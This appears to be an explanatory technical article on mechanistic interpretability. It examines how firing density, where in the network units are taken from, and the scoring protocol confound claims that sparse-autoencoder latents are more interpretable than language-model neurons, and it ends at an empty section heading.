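# Confounds in claims that sparse dictionaries find more interpretable units than neurons

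## Neurons, sparse dictionaries and how their interpretability is scored

Since 2023, several research groups have claimed that the units a sparse dictionary learns from a language model are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to rewrite the activity of one layer of a network, with only a few directions active on any token (a word or piece of a word). The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) attribute the field's preference for dictionaries largely to automated interpretability scores, which are higher for the learned units than for neurons, and then question that preference.

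A higher average score for dictionary units does not by itself show that they are more interpretable than neurons. An automated score depends on the unit, the texts used, the language model that describes the unit and the one that checks the description. Published comparisons have often set dictionary units against neurons that fired far more often, or against coordinates from another part of the network, and these differences can change a score without making anything easier to understand.

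### Neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the nonlinearity. In the simplest case the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive. Many recent models use a gated block, in which the activation of neuron $i$ is a product, $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different linear functions of the input and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. This product can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski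 show that large positive and large negative activations of one such neuron correspond to two nearly perpendicular input directions, so they count it as two units, called sign-split neurons, one for each sign.

Coordinates of the residual stream do not count as neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for layers with a "privileged basis", where something in the architecture, such as a nonlinear function, makes the individual coordinates special. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, since multiplying them all by an invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse can change the coordinates entirely without changing the model's output. It makes little sense to ask whether one coordinate of such a vector is interpretable, because nothing in the network distinguishes it from any other direction.

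Even where it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents, there is often no single answer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion to observations of network internals, including a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

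The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. By giving each property of the text its own nearly perpendicular direction, a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. The properties then interfere, so that when one is active, several others appear weakly active too. This interference is a small problem when each property is rare, because two rare properties seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial properties into two dimensions and recover them. The networks kept only the two most important properties when all five were common, but when the properties were rare, they stored extra ones in directions that weren't perpendicular. On this account, a neuron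 is polysemantic because many directions have a component along it, and the natural remedy is to look for the directions.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there are no overlapping directions. A dictionary that separates overlapping directions would not obviously help with such a neuron.

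### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a few active hidden units. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number per hidden unit, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from those numbers:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

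Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to hidden unit $i$. This hidden unit is a latent (many papers write "feature"), and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the left term punishes bad reconstruction and the right term, the L1 penalty, punishes activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a rougher copy. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, hold the length of each $d_i$ fixed, because otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. The penalty is also optional. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes dictionaries that learn from reconstruction error alone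 and get their sparsity from a rule that keeps the most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

This training objective rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction and has no term for interpretability, so whether the resulting latents are interpretable is an empirical question.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each latent therefore reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output, so researchers can replace the block with the transcoder when they trace how a model reached an answer.

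### Firing density and L0

How often a unit is active matters in almost every comparison of latents with neurons. The firing density of a unit is the share of tokens on which it is active. The L0 of a dictionary, or of a layer of neurons, is the average number of units active on one token. Imagine a table with $T$ rows for the tokens and $N$ columns for the units, and let $A$ be the number of cells in which a unit is active. L0 is $A/T$. The average of the units' densities is $A/(TN)$, and so

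$$\text{mean density} = \frac{\text{L0}}{N}.$$

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B that has about 131,000 latents and an average L0 of 51. The average latent is therefore active on 0.039% of tokens, or about one in 2,600.

For neurons, the count also requires deciding which activations to treat as zero, because the smooth nonlinear functions of recent models almost never return exactly zero. One option is top-k thresholding, which keeps the $k$ most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of about 50. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that gives a mean density of 0.5%, or 0.25% if each neuron counts twice, once per sign. The L0 is almost the same as that of the Gemma SAE, but the typical neuron fires about thirteen times as often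 as the typical latent.

Density also depends on the texts. Paulo and colleagues ran their 131,000-latent SAE over 10 million tokens in pieces of 256 tokens and found that on average 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. The share was 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1% with short pieces from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

### From activations to a score

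Automated scoring of units goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write and test a description of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to read through. Later work kept the same outline. Researchers record when a unit fires and choose some texts, one language model (the explainer) describes the unit, another (the scorer) predicts the unit's activity from the description, and the researchers compare the prediction with the record. These stages can be illustrated with an invented latent that fires on the word "degrees" after a number, strongly for temperatures and weakly for angles, and does not fire on university degrees.

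The experimenter starts by running the model over a body of text and storing the unit's activation on every token. Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web corpus and rescaled each unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Suppose the invented latent fires 2,000 times over 10 million tokens, a density of one in 5,000. In 1,600 of those cases the text gives a temperature and the activation is near 10, and in the other 400 it gives an angle and the activation is near 3.

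The experimenter then chooses which texts to show the explainer. According to Atkinson and Feucht's seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues used the 20 texts with the highest activation, out of 50,000, because these led to better descriptions than random texts. Paulo and colleagues show 40 texts of 32 tokens each, with marks around the active tokens and the activation strengths listed after each text. If the experimenter shows only top texts, the explainer for the invented latent gets only weather reports and might describe the latent as "the word 'degrees' in statements of temperature".

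The scorer then receives this description and some fresh texts, without the activations. What it has to do with them depends on the score.

For the simulation score, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $s_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

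The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and around 0 when the two are unrelated. Bricken and colleagues used the same procedure with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, so correlations reported in two papers may not be the same quantity.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so units are scored on few tokens, which makes the choice of texts difficult. Cunningham and colleagues used only 640 tokens per unit. If its firings are independent, the invented latent would not fire at all in about seven of every eight random samples of that size, and the correlation is undefined when the true activations are all zero. The usual solution is top-and-random sampling, which might take half of the texts from those that activate the unit most and the rest at random from the corpus. Bricken and colleagues point out that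 a rare unit seldom fires on the random half, so the test mostly measures whether the scorer can tell the unit's largest activations from zero.

Suppose the invented latent is scored on five top fragments and five random ones in which it does not fire. Each top fragment contains "degrees" once, with activation 10. The scorer predicts 10 on these words but also wrongly predicts 5 on the number before each. The correlation over the 640 tokens is 0.89. If the random fragments are replaced with five in which "degrees" refers to an angle and the activation is 3, the scorer predicts zero there, as the description implies. It then misses half of the tokens on which the latent fires, but the correlation falls only to 0.85 because the large activations dominate the sum.

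Paulo and colleagues propose to treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier instead. They argue that because a latent is off on nearly every token, most of what there is to predict is whether it fires at all. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the unit. In fuzzing, every text activates the unit and some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. In both cases the score is the scorer's accuracy. Detection costs them about \$590 per 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, compared with \$3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. On a set of 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

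EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where much of this pipeline originated, published a recipe for both tests in July 2024. Detection uses 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the unit's activation range, and 20 random texts that do not activate the unit. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the activating and non-activating texts, so that the larger group does not dominate. The weakest fifth of the invented latent's firings are on angles, which supply 10 of the 50 activating texts. A scorer given the temperature description misses these 10, accepts the other 40 and rejects all 20 random texts. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.9.

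For fuzzing, the recipe takes seven activating texts from each tenth of the range, marks five correctly and marks randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The temperature description again gets 0.9 if the scorer makes no mistakes. If the explainer had instead written "talk about the weather", detection would still give 0.9, since weather reports are easy to tell from random texts. In fuzzing, however, the scorer would have no reason to prefer a mark on "degrees" to one on "rain". It would accept 40 of the 50 correct markings but also 16 of the 20 wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods because detection tests whether a description fits the context, while fuzzing tests whether it fits the token.

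A description that is too broad can still score well on both tests. If a latent fires on "degrees" but not when the word refers to university degrees, a scorer given the description "the word 'degrees'" gets every activating text right, and 20 random texts will rarely include a university degree that would expose the error. EleutherAI makes the same criticism of simulation, using the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer could mark every "stop" as active and still reach a high correlation.

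### What a score measures

All three scores estimate how well one short description predicts a unit's activity on texts the experimenter chose. A neuron with two clear meanings will score badly if its short description mentions only one, so a low score does not show that nobody could understand the neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's activating texts by meaning before describing them, and reports a considerably higher correlation with the true activations than methods that write the description in one step.

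A description of when a unit fires doesn't show whether the network uses it. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same description would score equally well in both cases. Bricken and colleagues raise a further worry about dictionaries. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could reflect regularities in the text that the rest of the network ignores. They checked by switching latents off and watching the model's predictions change, a step that interpretability scoring doesn't include.

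Optimizing directly for the score can raise it substantially. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL and adjusted each to make its activity easier to predict from a description. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. The procedure did not require the network to use these directions.

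Bills and colleagues also used ablation scoring, which tests a neuron's effect on the network's output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and measures how much the output changes, compared with the change from replacing the activations with their average. Because this took a lot of compute, they mostly relied on correlation, which they judged a reasonable stand-in. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

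A latent can also score poorly yet have an interpretable effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues report a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose description got a detection score of only 0.6, close to chance. When they activated it, the model produced words related to reputation.

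## The comparisons behind the claim and the neurons they used

Papers that call latents more interpretable than neurons usually cite two studies from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mostly on the residual stream of a small multilayer model, and Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the neurons of a one-layer model. Both found that latents scored well above the alternatives, but they measured different advantages, because the "neurons" in Cunningham and colleagues' best-known result are residual-stream coordinates.

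### Latents against residual-stream coordinates

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with about 70 million parameters. Its residual stream has 512 coordinates, and the SAEs in the main comparison had 1,024 latents. The researchers scored 150 latents and 150 units from each of four other sets, and reported the averages by layer. The four sets were the 512 coordinates themselves (the default basis), random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from a bell curve.

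GPT-4 wrote each description from five of a unit's 20 most activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, which gave a top-and-random simulation score. The researchers used the weaker model for prediction because that step needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface returned for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

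The latents scored far above the other sets in the early layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. ICA scored about as well by layer 4, the second-to-last layer, and the latents had almost no advantage in the final layer. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five latents of the layer 1 dictionary, one that GPT-4 described as firing on the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The five average about 0.31, so the latents can outscore the alternatives even if many of their descriptions predict little.

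Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advantage shrinks in later layers. SAEs may work less well there, or the scoring may suit those layers badly, because a late unit is often best explained by its effect on the output, which the explainer is not given. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a study that tested only an early layer of this model would have reported a much larger advantage than one that tested only the last layer.

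The researchers also varied the dictionary's size. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, which is a problem for treating the score as evidence of superposition. The superposition hypothesis explains why a network would need more directions than dimensions. A dictionary with half as many latents as dimensions cannot have recovered that many directions, yet its latents still scored higher than the alternatives. Larger dictionaries do reconstruct the activations more accurately, so their advantage is that they capture more of the layer.

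The latents stayed ahead in two further checks. In one, the researchers scored units on random fragments only. In the other, they made PCA and ICA keep the same average number of units active as the dictionary, but they did not impose that limit on the residual-stream coordinates.

### Latents against the neurons of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer whose MLP block has 512 ReLU neurons. In such a model, a unit's effect on the next-token prediction is nearly linear, so researchers can easily read off which tokens the unit makes more likely. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the neuron activations from 8 billion tokens, and used one with 4,096 latents for the detailed comparison. The SAE takes the neuron activations as input, so the latents and neurons being compared come from the same place in the network.

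One SAE latent fires on text in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 most activating examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They say that they picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so the example shows that such latents exist but not how common they are.

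*Towards Monosemanticity* relied first on human judgement, which its authors trusted more than any metric, to assess how interpretable the typical latent is. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when a rater sees only the texts that activate them most, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed one hypothesis from the whole range and then rated each interval against it.

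The rubric has a maximum of 14 points. It gives up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the interpretation fits the strongly active tokens, 3 for how well it fits the tokens the unit promotes (makes more likely), and 3 for how specific it is. A unit whose promoted tokens fit only in part can earn one more point if the tokens that fit have clearly larger effects than the rest. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and the median latent interval scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

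A gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to attribute to noise, but the design has weaknesses. The only rater had also helped write the rubric, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 162 units were latents and how many were neurons. Hiding the labels also doesn't hide how often a unit fires. On the random examples in the automated test, 88% of the latents' activations were zero, compared with 54% of the neurons', so a rater who saw similar examples might often have guessed the type of unit. The points for specificity could also favour rare units. A unit that fired on every noun and nothing else would have a clear meaning, but a rater might still mark it down as unspecific.

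For the automated test, Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples, then predicted the unit's activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Ten of these were random, 30 came from across the unit's activation range, and 20 contained its top tokens in other contexts. The predictions correlated with the true activations much better for latents than for neurons. Bricken and colleagues then reweighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text. Many latents now scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They attribute this to the fact that nearly all the weight falls on random text, where latents fire so rarely that even a few false positives ruin the correlation.

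Their other automated test measures how well a description predicts a unit's output. Claude read the description and 100 candidate tokens, half of them random and half among those that the unit makes most likely to come next, and had to pick out the promoted ones. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This score doesn't use the unit's activity on sample texts, so it is less vulnerable to differences in firing density than the correlations are. However, the explainer had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description, so a unit also scores well if the tokens it promotes resemble one another.

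### Three vectors that could hold a "neuron"

The two studies differ in what they set against the latents, and the difference matters because an MLP block involves three vectors whose coordinates someone might call neurons. If $r$ is the residual stream that enters the block, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h, \qquad r' = r + m .$$

The nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, $h$ holds the hidden activations, $m$ is the block's output and $r'$ is the updated residual stream. In Pythia-70M, $h$ has 2,048 coordinates, while $r$ and $m$ have 512 each. Here, "neurons" refers only to the coordinates of $h$.

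This is because only $h$ has a privileged basis. As with word embeddings, rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

This trick fails for $h$, because rotating a vector before applying $\phi$ gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Take ReLU and the vector $(1,-1)$. Applying ReLU gives $(1,0)$, and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, training can favor giving individual coordinates of $h$ a meaning. This isn't guaranteed, and Bricken's polysemantic neurons are coordinates of this kind.

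The coordinates of the MLP output $m$ have no activation function of their own. In Pythia-70M, each one is a weighted sum of 2,048 neurons, so it would mix many meanings even if every neuron had only one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on tracing a model's computation used these output coordinates as the baseline for learned units. Using the MLP's hidden activations instead made the sets of units needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a grammar task about a hundred times smaller.

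### How good a baseline residual-stream coordinates are

Cunningham and colleagues note that residual-stream coordinates might still be interpretable, because other researchers had found that transformers tend to store information along them. In the paper's own scores, however, these coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. The paper's main result therefore shows that latents are more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions in the residual stream, but it is not evidence that they are more interpretable than neurons.

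An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), reached a different result with the same model and nearly the same protocol. In the residual stream at layer 2, latents scored no higher on average than the coordinates, and the coordinates clearly beat random directions. The post attributes this to a few coordinates that stay high throughout a fragment, such as one made up mostly of numbers. The description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" distinguishes such fragments from random ones, which produces a high correlation, but it doesn't explain which tokens within a fragment activate the coordinate most. When the author scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the latents beat the coordinates on both.

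The treatment of negative values may account for part of the disagreement. The post kept the coordinates' signs, whereas the paper set their negative activations to zero so that every unit would be non-negative, like a latent. The sign of a residual-stream coordinate has no special meaning in the network, so zeroing the negative values can remove half of what the coordinate does. For example, when the paper's researchers looked for the coordinate that best represents an apostrophe, they searched both the most positive and the most negative values and chose a coordinate from the negative side. Setting its negative values to zero would have removed its response to apostrophes.

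In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with real neurons and described their success as mixed. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired on any text. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half its latents active enough to score, and its average then covers only those latents. The post had a cleaner result on layer 1, where a dictionary of 2,048 latents scored higher than the 2,048 neurons, while PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons.

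The post also tested whether the latents owed their advantage to a learned threshold. A latent fires only when the activation along its direction exceeds the threshold, which removes weak and noisy responses, whereas a plain direction counts as active whenever its value is positive. Without the threshold, the latents still scored higher than neurons and random directions on top-and-random scoring. Adding a similar threshold to the neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly at most. These results come from one MLP dictionary and between 40 and 150 units per method, but the neurons tested were the right ones for the comparison.

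### Gated blocks and sign-split neurons

Negative neuron activations were a minor concern in both founding studies, because Bricken's model uses ReLU, which is never negative, and Pythia-70M uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17. Many newer models, including the Llama 3.1 8B model that Arora and colleagues study, have gated blocks, with activation $a = \sigma(g)\,u$. In Llama, $\sigma$ is the SiLU function, $\sigma(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, which is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. The factor $\sigma(g)$ therefore acts as a gate, and when it is open, the activation has the same sign as $u$, which can be positive or negative.

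In an invented example, a neuron's input has two coordinates, one equal to $g$ and the other to $u$. The activation is about 8.6 for $g=3, u=3$ and −8.6 for $g=3, u=-3$. When $g=-3$, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is −0.4 for $u=3$ and 0.4 for $u=-3$. The neuron responds strongly, with opposite signs, to two inputs at right angles to each other.

The same holds for almost any weights. While the gate is open, the activation is roughly the product $g\,u$. If $\hat g$ and $\hat u$ are the input directions that $g$ and $u$ measure, both scaled to length 1, this product is most positive along $\hat g+\hat u$ and most negative along $\hat g-\hat u$, and

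$$(\hat g+\hat u)\cdot(\hat g-\hat u) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

This explains why Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two signs of a gated neuron correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions. Text that pushes the neuron's activation up may have nothing in common with text that pushes it down. Negative activations also affect the rest of the network, because the block adds the activation times a fixed vector to its output, so a negative activation pushes the output in the opposite direction.

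Scoring such a neuron as one unit can make it look less interpretable than it is. Suppose that over 100 tokens a neuron has activation 8 on five tokens of French text, −8 on five closing brackets and 0 elsewhere, and that its description mentions only French. A scorer that follows the description perfectly predicts 8 on the French tokens and 0 on the rest, and these predictions have a correlation of 0.73 with the signed activations. If the experimenter takes absolute values first, the correlation falls to 0.69, and the top texts mix French with closing brackets, so the neuron seems polysemantic. Splitting the neuron into a positive unit, $\max(a,0)$, and a negative unit, $\max(-a,0)$, gives two units that each score 1 when each has its own description.

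Discarding the negative half, as Cunningham and colleagues did with residual-stream coordinates, would also give the French half a perfect score, but would leave the brackets out of the comparison. An SAE with ReLU avoids this problem because its latents cannot be negative and it can assign French and brackets to separate latents. Part of any SAE advantage over unsplit gated neurons may therefore come from how the experimenter counted units.

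### Residual-stream latents against MLP neurons

In the comparisons described so far, both sides came from the same vector. A reader can easily lose that match by taking a published score for residual-stream latents and setting it beside a published score for MLP neurons. The difference then combines the effect of the dictionary with the effect of the location:

$$\bar S_{\text{residual latents}} - \bar S_{\text{neurons}} = \big(\bar S_{\text{residual latents}} - \bar S_{\text{MLP latents}}\big) + \big(\bar S_{\text{MLP latents}} - \bar S_{\text{neurons}}\big),$$

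where $\bar S$ is an average score and the MLP latents come from an SAE trained on the neuron activations. Only the right-hand bracket compares a dictionary with the neurons that it rewrites. If the three averages were 0.35 for residual latents, 0.25 for MLP latents and 0.20 for neurons, the total gap would be 0.15, and two thirds of it would come from the location.

Location can affect scores even when neither side uses a dictionary. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the plain residual-stream coordinates at layer 2 scored higher than the neurons at layer 1 under the same protocol. The post attributes this largely to the scoring method, but someone who had called the residual-stream coordinates "features" would have seen an advantage for features over neurons.

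Some units in the residual stream should also be easy to describe, because the stream still contains the token's embedding. A latent that fires on one word can detect that word almost directly, and a scorer has little trouble with a description such as "the word 'file'". An MLP neuron in a later layer computes something from the stream that may be harder to describe in a sentence. It is uncertain how much of a score gap this explains, but single-word units can clearly raise an average. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and trained a new dictionary on it, many of the new dictionary's latents fired on a single token, and the median automated score was higher than for the trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, later found similar scores for trained and random models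 in many settings.

The right neurons to compare with depend on what the dictionary was trained on. For an SAE trained on an MLP's hidden activations, they are the coordinates of the same activation vector. A transcoder's latents can be compared with the MLP's neurons because both lie between the same input and output. The MLP output has no neurons of its own, so the closest substitute for an SAE trained there is the hidden layer that produces the output. A residual-stream SAE has no matching set of neurons, because the stream combines contributions from many MLP and attention layers, and the neurons of any one block account for only part of it.

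The table lists what differed between the two sides in each of the 2023 comparisons.

| Comparison | Learned units | Units called "neurons" | Other differences between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, residual stream | SAE latents, 1,024 per layer | Residual-stream coordinates, negatives set to zero | Latents have a learned threshold; coordinates count as active whenever they are positive |
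| Cunningham and colleagues, MLP | SAE latents | MLP neurons | Many latents never fired, so the average leaves them out |
| *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, residual stream, layer 2 | SAE latents | Residual-stream coordinates with their signs | Latents have a learned threshold; some coordinates stay high across whole fragments |
| *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, MLP, layer 1 | 2,048 SAE latents | 2,048 MLP neurons | Latents have a learned threshold, but they also won without it |
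| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 4,096 SAE latents | 512 MLP neurons with ReLU | On random examples, 88% of latent activations were zero, against 54% for neurons; the analysis leaves out 460 latents that fired never or almost never |

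## How a unit's firing rate changes its score

In the comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the latents fired much less often than the neurons. If correlation and detection scores are higher for units that fire rarely, whatever those units respond to, a dictionary could outscore neurons in any comparison that uses them merely because training made its latents fire rarely.

Whether rare units have an advantage depends on the sample of text. On text drawn at random, a rare unit gets a lower correlation than a common one for an equally good description. Adding many activating texts to the sample shrinks or removes this penalty, but it also hides most of the mistakes that an over-broad description of a rare unit would cause in ordinary text.

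### The correlation for an on/off unit

Consider a unit that is either on (1) or off (0) on each token, and a scorer that also answers 1 or 0. Let $p$ be the share of tokens in the sample on which the unit is on. This is the base rate, which equals the unit's firing density only if the sample is representative of ordinary text. The scorer's hit rate $h$ is the share of active tokens that it marks as active. Its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of inactive tokens that it wrongly marks as active. Altogether, the scorer marks a share

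$$q = ph + (1-p)f$$

of the tokens. The unit and the scorer are both on for a share $ph$ of the tokens, so their covariance is

$$ph - pq = ph - p\big(ph + (1-p)f\big) = p(1-p)(h-f).$$

The variances are $p(1-p)$ for the unit and $q(1-q)$ for the scorer. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the simulation score:

$$r = (h-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}} .$$

The table shows what happens when only the base rate changes. The quality of the description is fixed at $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, so the scorer finds nine in ten active tokens and wrongly marks one in twenty inactive ones as active.

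| Share of tokens on which the unit is on | Correlation | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 95% | 0.925 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 82% | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 15% | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 1.8% | 0.925 |

Suppose a scorer marks a share $h$ = 90% of a unit's active tokens and a share $f$ = 5% of its inactive ones. Its precision, the share of marked tokens on which the unit is active, is $ph/q$, where $p$ is the unit's firing rate and $q$ is the share of all tokens marked. If the unit is active on 20% of 1,000 tokens, the scorer marks 180 active tokens and 40 inactive ones, so precision is 82%. If the unit is active on 0.1% of 100,000 tokens, the scorer marks 90 active tokens and 4,995 inactive ones, so precision is 1.8%. Balanced accuracy, $(h + 1 - f)/2$, doesn't depend on $p$. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for a rare unit. At a firing rate of 0.1%, this scorer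 is right on 95% of tokens, while one that always answers "off" is right on 99.9%.

If the experimenter fills half of the sample with active tokens, every unit scores 0.85, however rare it is in ordinary text. In natural text, the unit with a density of 0.1% could match the common unit's 0.82 only if its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.03%, or about one mistake in 3,300 inactive tokens. Some descriptions are exact enough for this. For example, a scorer that looks for Arabic script will rarely mark an English word by mistake. Rare units can therefore score well in natural text if their descriptions are exact, but they score close to zero if their descriptions are loose.

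The formula also shows that a few mistakes are enough to produce the near-zero scores that many latents got when Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples, which included only 90 random tokens. For an on/off latent with a density of 0.1% and a hit rate of 0.9, the natural-text correlation is 0.95 if the scorer makes no mistakes on those 90 tokens. One mistake raises the estimated false-alarm rate to 1.1% and lowers the correlation to 0.26. Bricken and colleagues used rank correlation, which would give different figures. With so few random tokens, reweighting corrects the base rate but leaves a very noisy estimate for rare units. Someone measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.03% would need over 30,000 inactive tokens to see even ten false alarms.

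Top-and-random sampling balances texts rather than tokens, so the share of active tokens can still be small. The invented latent that fires on "degrees" was on for five of 640 tokens, a base rate of 0.8%. With the same $h$ and $f$ as before, an on/off latent with this base rate would score 0.32. That is better than the 0.12 it might get in natural text, but far below the 0.82 of a neuron that fires on a fifth of all tokens. The low base rate therefore still reduces the scores of rare latents in this design, and any advantage they have must come from a higher hit rate or fewer false alarms.

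Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument about their random-only check, in which all scores were much lower but the latents stayed ahead. They argue that the check probably understates the latents' lead, because latents fire on fewer tokens of a given fragment than the other units do. This is reasonable, but the check may have penalized rare units less than it appears to. The standard protocol accepts a random fragment only if the unit's activation varies within it, so a latent must fire at least once in each 64-token fragment. If the random-only check kept this rule, the rarest latent had a base rate of at least 1.6%, which would give a correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.12 in the example above.

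### Over-broad descriptions of rare units

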